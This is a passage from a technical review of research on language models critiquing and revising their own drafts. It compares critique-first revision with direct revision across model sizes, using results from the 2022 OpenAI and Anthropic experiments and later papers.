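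The small models' critiques were a more likely cause. Labellers rated these models' critiques of their own summaries as less helpful, and the critique step always produced a critique, even for a perfect summary. The reviser had trained on critiques written by people, which were mostly sound, so it had learned to follow critiques. If a small model's critique wrongly stated that the summary omitted some event, the reviser would probably add the event. A direct reviser could make the same mistake, but it had no false statement in its context prompting it. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

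With the gate in place, small models' revisions had little effect on quality, probably because the gate rejected many of the damaging ones. The forced results suggest that critiques are harmless for a weak model only if something else catches the bad revisions. A developer who looked only at the gated results might miss this.

### Faults the model detects but doesn't describe

Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model can describe the faults it detects. For detection, they took two summaries from a model and kept the one with the better critiqueability score. For description, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism. They then compared the quality of the summaries chosen each way.

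The models were better at detecting problems than at describing them, even though description had help from a person who could dismiss invalid critiques. Showing people eight critiques of each summary narrowed the gap but didn't seem to close it. The gap was about the same size in all five models, including the more capable ones. OpenAI concluded that its models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

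Detection again did better than description on logic puzzles, but description did better on adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. In these tests, a program checked every critique against the right answer, which gave description a large advantage. Addition errors are also easy to describe, since a critique only has to name the wrong digit and its correct value.

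The researchers suggest that the detector might partly rely on writing style, predicting problems in a summary because it matches the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to have them. That would improve its predictions without giving the model anything useful to write in a critique.

A written critique therefore conveys only part of the information the model has about its draft. If the critique omits the most serious fault, the revision may not fix it. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports a related weakness in later models that check solutions step by step. Their critiques are often short and superficial, and repeat the original reasoning without examining it.

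The gap may also help explain why choosing among direct revisions worked so well. The critiqueability score can reflect a fault that the model never describes, whereas the helpfulness score can only rank critiques the model has written. This explanation fits another test, in which Saunders and colleagues gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one that a labeller had deliberately made misleading. The critiqueability score identified the honest summary more often than the helpfulness score of the best critique did. Sampling more critiques improved the helpfulness method, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the critiqueability score.

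The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favours nit-picking. For one summary of a politician's views on human rights, all five distinct critiques concerned the word "principals". The highest-scoring one, at 0.73, gave the correct word, "principles", and a labeller marked the critique as helpful. A reviser that followed it would correct the spelling but might change nothing else.

### Later critics trained on the revisions they produce

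Researchers have since tried to get a useful critique on the first attempt, by rewarding critics when the revision turns out well.

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) used OpenAI's summarisation data, with GPT-3 as the reviser and a much smaller model as the critic. Revisions were scored from 0 to 100 by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a human-written summary. Direct revision scored 50.9, and revision guided by a critic trained to imitate human critiques scored about the same, at 50.7. Training the critic with the revisions' ROUGE scores as its reward raised this to 52.6, though part of that small lead over direct revision may come from training on the measure used in the test. Revisions guided by human-written critiques scored 55.8.

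Akyürek and colleagues also say that direct revision did better in the largest models in both 2022 experiments, but neither 2022 paper reports this for a single direct revision.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* reports a more recent comparison on summaries. Five Llama models wrote drafts and revised them, either directly or using critiques from a separate critic. GPT-4 compared each revision with its draft. Each score is the percentage of comparisons that the revision won, counting ties as half. Direct revision scored 77.6.

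| Critic | Before training on revision outcomes | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.4 | 86.0 |
| Auto-J-13B | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| UltraCM-13B | 72.6 | 89.6 |

Before training, three of the five critics did worse than direct revision. After training, four did clearly better and the fifth came within 0.2 points. These gains didn't require choosing among several critiques for each draft, so the selection in effect happened during training. But most of the critiques came from a model other than the reviser, so the scores don't measure what a model gains by critiquing itself. Direct revision also got only one attempt, without the eight rewrites that made it a strong competitor in 2022.

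## How the size of the critic and of the reviser changes the gain

The results of the two 2022 experiments seem to conflict, because critiques helped small models in Anthropic's harmlessness experiment but large models in OpenAI's summarisation experiment.

Some of this conflict comes from comparing different quantities. OpenAI's result for large models was mainly a revision gain, since both direct and critiqued revisions beat the drafts. The critique gain from a single, unselected critique was close to zero for large models in both experiments.

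The results for small models do conflict. Critiques made their answers more harmless, but small models did exceptionally badly when they had to replace every summary with a critiqued revision. ("Small" means fewer parameters in Anthropic's paper and a higher loss in OpenAI's.)

### Why small models might do well in one test and badly in the other

The experiments differed in at least five ways that could affect small models.

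| | Harmlessness experiment | Summarisation experiment | Possible effect on small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models learned to revise | Worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on critiques and rewrites by people | Fine-tuning on sound critiques may teach a model to follow its own bad ones |
| Typical fault | The answer helps with something harmful | The summary omits or misstates a detail | Harm may be easier to recognise than an omission |
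| Typical fix | Advise against the request | Add the right fact from the passage | A poor critique can still lead to a warning, but rarely to the right fact |
| Instructions | The critique request adds guidance | The task is the same with or without a critique | A small model may need the extra guidance |
| Scorer | A preference model | People comparing the revision with the draft | A preference model may reward a flat refusal, while a person may notice an invented fact |

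Neither team changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the two papers how much each contributed. The type of fix probably matters most. In the wifi example, almost any criticism pushes the model towards the same warning, whereas no single fix works for every faulty summary. A critic that wrongly called the wifi answer racist might still get the reviser to drop the hacking app.

A rough formula shows how the same process could produce both patterns. Suppose each draft has one fault, and define four probabilities:

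- m: direct revision leaves the fault in place.
- n: the critique identifies the fault, given that direct revision would have left it.
- f: the reviser fixes the fault once the critique has identified it.
- d: the critique spoils a revision that would have been good without it.

Assume that the reviser fixes an otherwise missed fault only when the critique identifies it. The critique gain, measured as the change in the share of good revisions, is then m · n · f − d. Here are some invented values:

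| Task and model | m | n | f | d | Critique gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm, small model | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| Obvious harm, large model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Missing detail, small model | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Missing detail, large model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

A more capable model needs less help, which lowers m. It also writes better critiques and uses them better, which raises n and f. The gain can therefore rise or fall with size, depending on the task.

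### Two maths models with and without critiques

Bilal and colleagues tested two models with and without the critique step in a method that refines eight solutions to each maths problem. They conclude that critiques are "especially useful for weaker models". The average gain from the critique over five benchmarks was about 3.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

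These averages give each benchmark equal weight, although some contain few problems. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and the AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40.

| Benchmark | Gain from critiques, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gain from critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 1 problem | None |
| AIME25 | 2 problems | 1 problem |
| AMC | 2 problems | 1 problem |
| OlympiadBench | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |
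| MATH500 | 12 problems (2.4 points) | 6 problems (1.2 points) |

On the three smallest benchmarks, the 1.5B model gained five problems and the 7B model gained two. That three-problem difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between their average gains. On OlympiadBench and MATH500 alone, the average gains are practically the same, at 1.95 and 1.75 points. The models sampled their solutions at random, so another run could easily change three answers.

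The models differ in more than size. The 7B model is a maths specialist that its developers also trained to follow instructions, so a general 7B model might have gained more or less. For both models, the critique version also had the advantage of extra text and compute.

The ablation also scores the majority vote rather than single revisions. In the full method, individual corrections were noisy, and for some models and rounds they turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Voting kept many of these mistakes out of the final answer. A single critiqued revision of one draft doesn't have that protection, so the result may not apply to it.

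### Changing one model at a time

When one model acts as both critic and reviser, using a larger model changes both roles at once. Kim and colleagues tested the roles separately on 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. They compared critiques from a smaller and a larger critic using the same reviser, and compared a smaller and a larger reviser using the same draft and critique.

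The table shows how much the judge model's two grades and the revision gain change from the smaller model to the larger one, on a 10-point scale.

| Reviser | Critic | Critique quality | How closely the revision followed it | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3, 8B → 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3, 8B → 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3, 8B → 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
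| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama, 8B → 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, 8B → 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Qwen3, 4B → 32B | Qwen3-32B | Same critique | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | Qwen3-32B | Same critique | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Llama, 3B → 70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Same critique | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Llama, 8B → 70B | Llama-3.3-70B | Same critique | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Larger critics wrote slightly better critiques, but this raised the revision gain by only 0.09 points on average. Larger revisers followed the critique much more closely and raised the gain by 0.39 points on average.

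In the last four rows, larger models carry out more of a critique's suggestions, so f probably rises with the reviser's size. These rows don't measure the gain from critique because the comparison doesn't include direct revision. A 32B model might also beat a 4B model by 0.375 points when both revise without a critique.

Critic size appears to matter less than reviser size, but its effect isn't small compared with the gain from adding a critique. In a separate test on the same benchmark, scored out of 100, Qwen3-8B improved its drafts by 0.97 points without a critique and by 1.49 points with critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, so the critique added 0.52 points. On the same scale, replacing an 8B critic with a 32B critic added 0.94 points for the same reviser. The two figures come from different model families, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that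 the choice of critic can matter as much as whether to use one.

Training the critic mattered more than its size. Kim and colleagues trained an 8B critic for this reviser, and it produced a revision gain of 2.78 points. Its critique gain was therefore 1.81 points, over three times that of the 120B model without this training.

### Why a better critique can be harder to use

Two Qwen3 revisers followed the larger critic's advice less closely, although the judge rated that advice more highly. Kim and colleagues describe a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the 8B reviser made most of them. The 32B critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The reviser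 added a few symbols and one subtler exchange but did not connect the rival to the climax.

The judge rated the larger model's critique 9.00 and the smaller model's 8.33, but the reviser scored only 3.50 for following the larger model's critique and 8.75 for following the smaller model's. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose examples where the reviser followed the higher-rated critique less well, so this example shows how that can happen but not how often it does. On average, the larger critics still led to slightly better revisions.

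They also trained three critics from the same 8B starting point, each for a different reviser, and used their critiques to create training data for Qwen3-8B. Training on this data improved Qwen3-8B's first answers by 2.29 points when the critic had been trained for Llama-3.2-3B, 2.75 points when it had been trained for Qwen3-4B, and 3.63 points when it had been trained for Qwen3-8B itself. A critic apparently learns to suggest changes that its particular reviser can make, and some of what it learns also helps other models.

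### Even a tiny critic helped a large reviser

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test that did include direct revision. They used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four of Google's Gemma 3 models. They varied the size of the drafter, the critic or the reviser while keeping the other two fixed.

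The tasks were planning meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and writing a missing sentence in a story. For each task, the table shows the gap between the best and worst results across critic sizes and across reviser sizes. The last two columns show the critique gain from the 0.6B critic, first with a 32B reviser and then averaged over all six reviser sizes.

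| Task | Spread across critic sizes | Spread across reviser sizes | Critique gain, 32B reviser | Critique gain, all revisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 9.00 | 32.00 | 9.67 | 10.34 |
| News summaries | 8.00 | 23.40 | 4.56 | 5.21 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.89 | 13.39 | 7.97 | 7.86 |
| Programs | 4.00 | 50.00 | 9.03 | 11.06 |
| Story sentences | 0.56 | 5.61 | 3.71 | 4.01 |

(The scores for story sentences are ratings by GPT-4. The others are percentages.)

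This evidence suggests that a critique can help even when the critic is much weaker than the reviser. Yang and colleagues conclude that critic size has little effect on the results. That is fair for the program and story tasks, but less so for the news summaries, where results varied by 8 points across critic sizes and the 0.6B critic added only about 5 points.

A larger critic can catch errors that a smaller one misses. In one meeting plan, the draft gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75 and scheduled Nancy before she was free. The 0.6B critic caught only the first error, while the 32B critic caught both. The researchers graded samples of critiques by hand and found that the small critic mostly missed errors rather than inventing more of them. On logic puzzles, 36% of its critiques were misleading, compared with 30% of the 32B critic's.

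Yang and colleagues argue that the gain from critiques can't come from additional computation alone, because direct revision also gets a second pass. But they didn't give the direct reviser any text of similar length in place of the critique. They also capped every output at 700 tokens, so the system could write up to 1,400 tokens after the draft with a critique, but only 700 without one. The extra room for reasoning might matter a great deal on a logic puzzle.

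The averages also don't show whether the critique gain shrinks as the reviser gets larger, the question that the 2022 experiments raised. The 32B reviser gained about as much as the average reviser, so there is no sign that the gain disappears by that size. But the 32B column averages over drafts from models of all six sizes, while every draft in the last column came from the 32B model. Weaker drafts may leave more for a critique to fix, which could hide a decline with reviser size. The paper doesn't give the critique gain for each reviser separately.

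### What small revisers do with good critiques

When the fixed models had 32 billion parameters, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size produced revisions that scored below the drafts. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures in which a 0.6B model revised a 32B model's draft using a 32B model's critique. In 41 of them, the small reviser damaged correct parts of the draft while trying to apply a critique that wasn't misleading.

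Small revisers can apparently ruin a draft even when the critique is sound, so the poor results of small models in the summarisation experiment may not be due only to misleading critiques, the most obvious explanation. The comparison isn't exact, because in 2022 each model revised its own draft, and a 0.6B model can do much more damage when it rewrites a 32B model's draft. The number of damaging combinations fell to 9 of 30 with 14B models in the fixed roles, and to 8 with 8B models.

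These models learned the task from examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning on human critiques can't be the only reason that small revisers do badly. But the failures are measured against the draft, and the same small model might have done even worse without a critique. The failures therefore aren't evidence that the critique gain was negative.

In the other nine failures, the critique was misleading and the 0.6B reviser followed it, while the 32B reviser ignored it and kept the original solution. Bilal and colleagues report a similar case with their 7B maths model. The model had correctly found an angle of 28°, but its critique gave the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The reviser reworked the argument without using that equation and got 28° again. They present this as a success for self-critique, although the answer was right before the critique and the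 critique's correction was wrong. It is better evidence that a capable reviser can keep a correct answer despite a bad critique, which keeps d low.

### Accurate feedback helps larger revisers more

Removing the critic's mistakes makes it easier to see how f changes with size. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

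In one condition, the model received the checklist items that its last answer had failed. In another, it revised without any feedback and could stop when it was satisfied. After four revisions, the difference between the two pass rates grew with the reviser's size in a family of Qwen models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1:

| Reviser | Without feedback | With failed items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
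| 1.5B | 0.2% | 22.7% | 22.5 points |
| 7B | 1.6% | 44.8% | 43.2 points |
| 14B | 5.2% | 53.2% | 48.0 points |
| 32B | 3.7% | 57.6% | 53.9 points |

Among the Llama 3.1 models, the difference rose from 29.1 points at 8B to 65.1 at 70B, then fell to 59.1 at 405B.

These differences measure how much accurate outside information helps revisers of different sizes, not the gain from self-critique, because the feedback came from a grader with access to the checklist. They still fit the summarisation pattern, in which a model needed enough ability to turn a good critique into a better answer.

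*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes a test in which models received a draft, a target length and the exact number of words to add or remove. Among Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, the larger ones didn't consistently come closer to the requested change. Even the 32B model sometimes removed too many words, despite being given the exact number. Following a critique of a story is a different skill from hitting a word count, though, and a larger model may improve more at one than the other.

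### Why the gain might shrink in large models

One explanation for the harmlessness result is that large models identify the fault without writing a critique, which would lower m in the formula. In the printed examples from the summarisation experiment, the largest model's direct revision usually added the same point as a revision made after a critique, which fits this explanation. The WritingBench comparison fits it too, since the Qwen3-32B reviser gained only 0.017 points when it used its own critique instead of one from an 8B model.

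However, critiques from the 0.6B critic still produced gains of 3.7 to 9.7 points with a 32B reviser, which suggests that the reviser had not already diagnosed every fault the critic could find. The reviser may have had the knowledge to find those faults but failed to use it until a critique pointed them out. The extra token allowance could also account for some of the gain.

A more direct test would be to ask the same model separately for a critique and a direct revision, then measure how often the direct revision fixes the fault the critique describes. If this rate rises with model size while the gain from critiquing first falls, it becomes much more plausible that larger models diagnose faults without writing them down. None of these experiments reports this rate.

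The gain might also shrink because direct revision leaves less room for improvement. If direct revision produces a good answer 95% of the time, even a perfect critique can add only 5 percentage points. The harmlessness experiment probably had this problem, since the first revision usually left little harm to remove.

Accuracy scores allow a simple correction. If direct revision scores a% and critiqued revision scores b%, the critique removes a share (b − a) / (100 − a) of the remaining errors. Applied to the two largest benchmarks in the maths ablation, this gives:

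| Benchmark | Errors removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Errors removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| MATH500 | 5.4% | 6.1% |

After this adjustment, the stronger model gains more on both benchmarks. On MATH500, the critique added fewer points to its score but removed a slightly larger share of its errors. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the adjustment doesn't account for one benchmark's remaining problems being harder than another's. Still, if critiques help weaker models more, the weaker model should gain more even after the adjustment, and it doesn't here.

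Large models may also need less prompting to work out what a principle asks for. A small model told to remove harmful content may not recognise that instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi are harmful until it has written that the hacking is illegal, while a large model may recognise this immediately.

Lee and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also gave two models the complete checklist without telling them which items their answers had failed. This resembles direct revision with a detailed set of principles. After one revision, the pass rate of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7% to 45.0%, and that of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7%. Without the checklist, neither pass rate changed by more than about one percentage point, so even the stronger model evidently needed explicit criteria.

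The checklist items may have revealed part of the answer, since the researchers wrote most of them from reference answers. A principle such as "remove harmful content" contains no such hints. But if a capable model needs this much help with a demanding standard, the small gains in the harmlessness experiment may have more to do with how obvious the standard was than with the size of the model.

### Models that reason before they answer

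Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before their visible answer, and they may criticise the draft there even during direct revision. If they do, comparing direct revision with critique-first revision measures what a separate critique adds to the checking the model already does.

When a model reasons at length before answering, a small critique gain could mean either that criticism doesn't help or that the model has already criticized its own work. This ambiguity probably affects the Qwen3 results from Yang and colleagues less, because a 700-token limit leaves little room for long reasoning before the answer. For the same reason, their gains may not apply to models that have that room.

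If reasoning models criticise their drafts unasked, their direct revisions should improve on the drafts. *RefineBench* offers only weak support for this. Over four revisions without feedback, proprietary reasoning models' pass rates changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. The scores had plenty of room to rise, as the best model finished at 31.3%.

Comparing related models gives slightly stronger support. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons first improved by 1.4 points, while the version that answers immediately fell by 1.6. But the reasoning version started lower and still finished behind, at 17.4% against 19.3%. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.2 points and GPT-4o lost 1.4, but those models differ in more than reasoning. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may revise better.

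When Lee and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer, it scored higher, but its improvement from one revision to the next stayed about the same. The longer reasoning seems to have improved the first answer more than the revisions.

The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, is a clue to what happens to the unseen critique. It became 69.7% shorter after the first answer, and phrases associated with checking and self-correction became much rarer. In one probability problem, the model reconsidered its approach several times before its first answer, but by the third turn it called the solution complete and said no substantive changes were needed. Between the first and second turns, 2.6% of its results changed from correct to incorrect, and 1.4% changed from incorrect to correct.

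If a model has stopped checking its work, asking it for a written critique might make it start again, and this benefit would have little to do with the model's size. *RefineBench* doesn't test this, because no condition asks the model to write a critique of its own answer before revising. An experiment could test it by comparing direct and critiqued revision in one model, with reasoning switched on and off. If the gain from a written critique is small because the model already critiques its answer in its hidden reasoning, the written critique should help more with reasoning off. If the model stops checking after its first answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did, the critique should help even with reasoning on.

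## What the critique says: specific, generic, irrelevant or absent

A critique might help only because it makes the model recheck its draft or gives it more text to process. If so, a vague critique should help as much as a precise one. Researchers have tested this by replacing the critique with other text, such as a fixed sentence or a critique of a different draft.

A generic critique splits the critique gain into two parts:

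critique gain = (specific − generic) + (generic − direct)

Each word stands for the average score of revisions made under that condition. The first bracket is the effect of the critique's specific details, and the second is the effect of any call for improvement, however vague.

### In an early test, generic feedback brought much of the gain

In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, then give feedback on it and revise it for up to four rounds. They compared three versions of this process. In the first, the feedback was meant to point to particular phrases and propose a concrete change, such as avoiding repeated calculations in a loop to speed up a slow program. In the second, the feedback was generic, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". In the third, the model kept revising without feedback, which provides a direct-revision baseline.

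| Task | Direct | Generic | Specific | Generic − direct | Specific − generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Inventing acronyms | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 | 31.2 | 12.0 |

The program score is the percentage of programs that the model optimised, and the other two scores are win rates. GPT-3.5 generated the acronyms, and ChatGPT did the other two tasks. Both models are now several generations old.

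Specific, actionable feedback scored highest on all three tasks, and the researchers concluded that it is important. But generic feedback accounts for 44% of the gain from critique on programs and over 70% on each of the other tasks.

Generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" still states the goal of the revision, as a principle does. If the prompt without feedback didn't state that goal, generic feedback is the closer match to direct revision as defined here, because a reviser in direct revision always sees the principle. The last column would then show the gain from the critique, 1.5 points for programs and 2.4 for acronyms.

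The zero for sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion, is harder to interpret. In discussing the ablation, Madaan and colleagues write only that the task fails without feedback. The direct revisions were probably not all worthless. Elsewhere in the paper, first drafts for this task score 33.9 on average and three rounds of feedback raise them only to 36.8, so those scores must be on a different scale from the ablation's.

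A win rate of zero means that the judge never chose a direct revision, which could happen if the model returned its draft unchanged. If the draft already turns a glowing review into a mildly negative one, a model told only to revise may see nothing left to do, whereas feedback that the review could be more negative gives it a direction. This would explain why even generic feedback scored 31.2, but the paper doesn't test it. Either way, 43.2 points is a poor estimate of how much a critique improves a revision when the model already knows the goal.

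On tasks with several aspects of quality, such as acronyms, the feedback step also gave numerical scores, which the method used to choose among successive versions. Some of the acronym gain may therefore come from selection. The feedback prompts also included worked examples of good feedback, which show the model what people value in an answer and might also have helped a model that revised without writing feedback first.

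The method barely improved ChatGPT's accuracy in mathematics, from 74.8% to 75.0%, apparently because in 94% of cases its feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five points. A critique that approves the draft gives the reviser nothing to change, even if the prompt asks for specific feedback.

### Critiques of the wrong problem

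A generic sentence differs from a real critique in length as well as content. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) added a stricter control that used real critiques of unrelated problems. These have the length and style of a useful critique but discuss errors the draft doesn't contain.

They study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Here the student is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the teacher is one with 70 billion. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher critiques the attempt and then writes a corrected solution. The student trains to produce the corrected solution from the problem, its own attempt and the critique.

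For the ablation, the researchers built three training sets from about 10,000 problems. The problems, attempts and corrected solutions were identical in all three. Only the critiques differed:

- Relevant critiques identified the error in the attempt.
- Unrelated critiques came from other problems.
- The generic critique was always "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution."

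The trained models then took four mathematics tests. They received only the problem and answered it without a draft, critique or revision. The scores therefore show how the content of critiques affects training, not whether a critique improves a revision when the model is in use.

| Critiques in the training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 85.5% | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
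| Generic | 85.7% | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Unrelated | 85.6% | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Student before this training | 85.3% | 50.6% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

(The first three rows are averages over three training runs.)

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the critique's content made no difference. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to the student already being near the best it could do. Higher scores were possible on the test, since the teacher scores 96.1%, but this training didn't bring the student closer to that score with any kind of critique.

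Relevant critiques scored highest on the three harder tests. Their lead over the generic sentence was only two problems on AMC23 and between one and two on AIME24, though these margins look large as percentages. On MATH-500, the lead was 1.5 points, or about seven or eight problems out of 500. Because relevant critiques led on all three tests, a small but real effect is plausible.

The comparison between relevant and unrelated critiques has fewer confounds, because both are full-length and written by the same teacher. Relevance added 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 13.4 points (about five problems) on AMC23. If critiques worked only by adding text to the training examples, these differences shouldn't exist.

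Unrelated critiques also did worse than the generic sentence on all three harder tests, although the gap on AIME24 is a third of a problem. On AMC23, the student scored lower than it had before training. The researchers infer that mismatched critiques mislead the student. A milder explanation is that unrelated critiques are harder to ignore because they change every time, while a student can quickly learn to ignore a sentence that never changes. Both explanations apply only if the student reads the critiques during training.

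In a separate ablation on the full training data, the researchers removed the critiques altogether and reported relative drops of "up to 114%" on AMC23. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so they must have divided the gap by the lower score. With critiques, the Llama student scored 37.5% in the main experiment, which is 114% more than 17.5%. Without them, it probably solved seven of the 40 problems instead of 15.

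This overstates what the critiques contributed, because 17.5% is below the student's score before training. Without a critique, the student learned from examples that paired its own attempt, often wrong, with a correct solution but didn't explain the difference. Ordinary distillation, which also leaves out the attempt, scored 27.5% on AMC23. Its average over five mathematics tests was 43.7%, compared with 46.9% for training with critiques. In the ablation, critiques may have helped partly by repairing a problem that the flawed attempts created.

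How informative a critique is can also depend on the draft. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues had another model rate how informative 20,000 of the teacher's critiques were. It gave the top mark to 42.3% of the critiques of wrong answers and 4.2% of the critiques of right answers. An experimenter who compared drafts that received informative critiques with drafts that received vague ones would therefore mostly be comparing bad drafts with good ones. The ablation avoids this problem by swapping the critiques while keeping the drafts fixed.

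Critiques of correct answers were still useful. When the researchers varied the mix of correct and incorrect attempts in a set of 25,000 examples, the student did best with an even split, averaging 39.9%. It averaged 38.6% with only correct attempts and 36.8% with only incorrect ones.

The paper includes only one example in which the models were given a critique before answering, and that critique was irrelevant. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer divisible by five distinct primes, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310. The original Llama model started listing multiples of each prime and didn't reach the answer, while the trained student solved the problem despite the critique.

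### A reason and a suggestion worked only together

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, provide a comparison much closer to principle-guided revision. Their system first writes a set of criteria for judging a particular answer to a reasoning problem. For each criterion, a second model then writes four things in order:

1. A score from 0 to 5.
2. A reason for the score.
3. A suggestion for a specific edit, such as inserting a step that rules out negative values before the conclusion.
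4. The revised answer.

The criterion serves as the principle, although the system writes each criterion for a single answer instead of reusing it. The reason and the suggestion form the critique. The model writes them at inference time, so they are in its context as it revises, unlike the critiques in the distillation experiment.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with some parts left out. All versions saw the same criteria. GPT-5 then scored the original and revised answers on the relevant criterion.

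| What the model writes before the revision | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggestion | 73.54% |
| Score and reason | 61.57% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.48% |
| Nothing | 62.35% |

The last row is direct revision, since the model rewrites the answer given only the answer and the criterion. The full critique therefore has a critique gain of 11.2 points. The held-out test set has 23,619 examples, so chance in the choice of test items can't explain an effect this large.

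The model did slightly worse when its critique contained only a reason or only a suggestion than when it wrote no critique. This is strange, because the part that remained was still good. When the researchers removed the suggestion, the reasons matched GPT-5's reference reasons about as well as before, with a score of 0.748 instead of 0.750. An accurate diagnosis evidently didn't help this model unless it also wrote down what to do. A suggestion without a reason didn't help either, even though it also stayed close to the reference. Du and colleagues conclude that both diagnosis and edit planning are crucial. That fits the numbers, but it doesn't explain why a clear instruction to insert a missing step should be useless on its own.

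The training data may have favoured the full version. GPT-5 wrote the reason, the suggestion and the revised answer for every example. If it suggested adding a check and then added one, a model trained on the suggestion can learn why the check appears. The direct reviser has to learn the same rewrite without the reason or suggestion. Training it on rewrites that GPT-5 had made without first writing either would have been fairer and might have raised its score.

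Other results in the paper also suggest that training on part of the data held the reduced versions back. An untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote all four parts, improved 69.49% of answers, more than any of the three reduced versions. An untrained 14-billion-parameter Mistral model improved 73.79%, about the same as the full system. Neither comparison is direct, because the untrained models are larger and from different generations.

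The ablation also reports only the share of answers that improved. A direct reviser that left more good answers unchanged would score lower on this measure even if it made no answers worse. For a 7B version of the full system, 20.11% of answers stayed the same and 6.72% got worse, but the paper doesn't give this breakdown for direct revision.

### A diagnosis built from test results

A critique can be more informative when its writer has seen the answer fail. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system for revising "skills", which are written instructions that an AI agent follows for a certain kind of task. The agent tries the task with the current skill, and a program checks the result. The system then writes a diagnosis from the record of the attempt and the failed checks, rewrites the skill and tries again, for up to three rounds. It keeps the version that tested best.

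In one case, an agent had to speed up a shopping website. With the original skill, the checkout page took 916 milliseconds, above the limit of 800, while the site's other checks passed. The diagnosis included these results and attributed the failure to the skill being too rigid and giving the agent no fallback when its first plan fell short. The revised skill instructed the agent to measure the slow step, make the smallest useful change and preserve what already worked, and the site then passed.

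A critic could learn about the 916 milliseconds only from repeated test runs. The diagnosis uses outside information, so its effect can't count as a gain from self-critique, but it can still show what kind of information a reviser needs. The researchers removed or replaced parts of the system and counted how many of 86 tasks GPT-5.5 completed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 53 |
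| Free rewriting in place of structured edits | 52 |
| No library of general repair principles | 45 |
| No link from each edit to an action by the agent | 44 |
| No record of what to preserve | 42 |
| Original skill, never revised | 35 |
| Free rewriting from raw test feedback only | 33 |
| No diagnosis | 28 |

Removing the diagnosis did the most damage, leaving the system seven tasks below the unrevised skill. But the system also uses the diagnosis to decide whether a skill needs revising and to look up repair principles, so removing it disables those functions too. In addition, a system that keeps the best version it has tested should never finish that far below the original, except by chance in repeated runs. The drop from 53 to 28 is therefore an unreliable measure of what the diagnosis adds as a critique.

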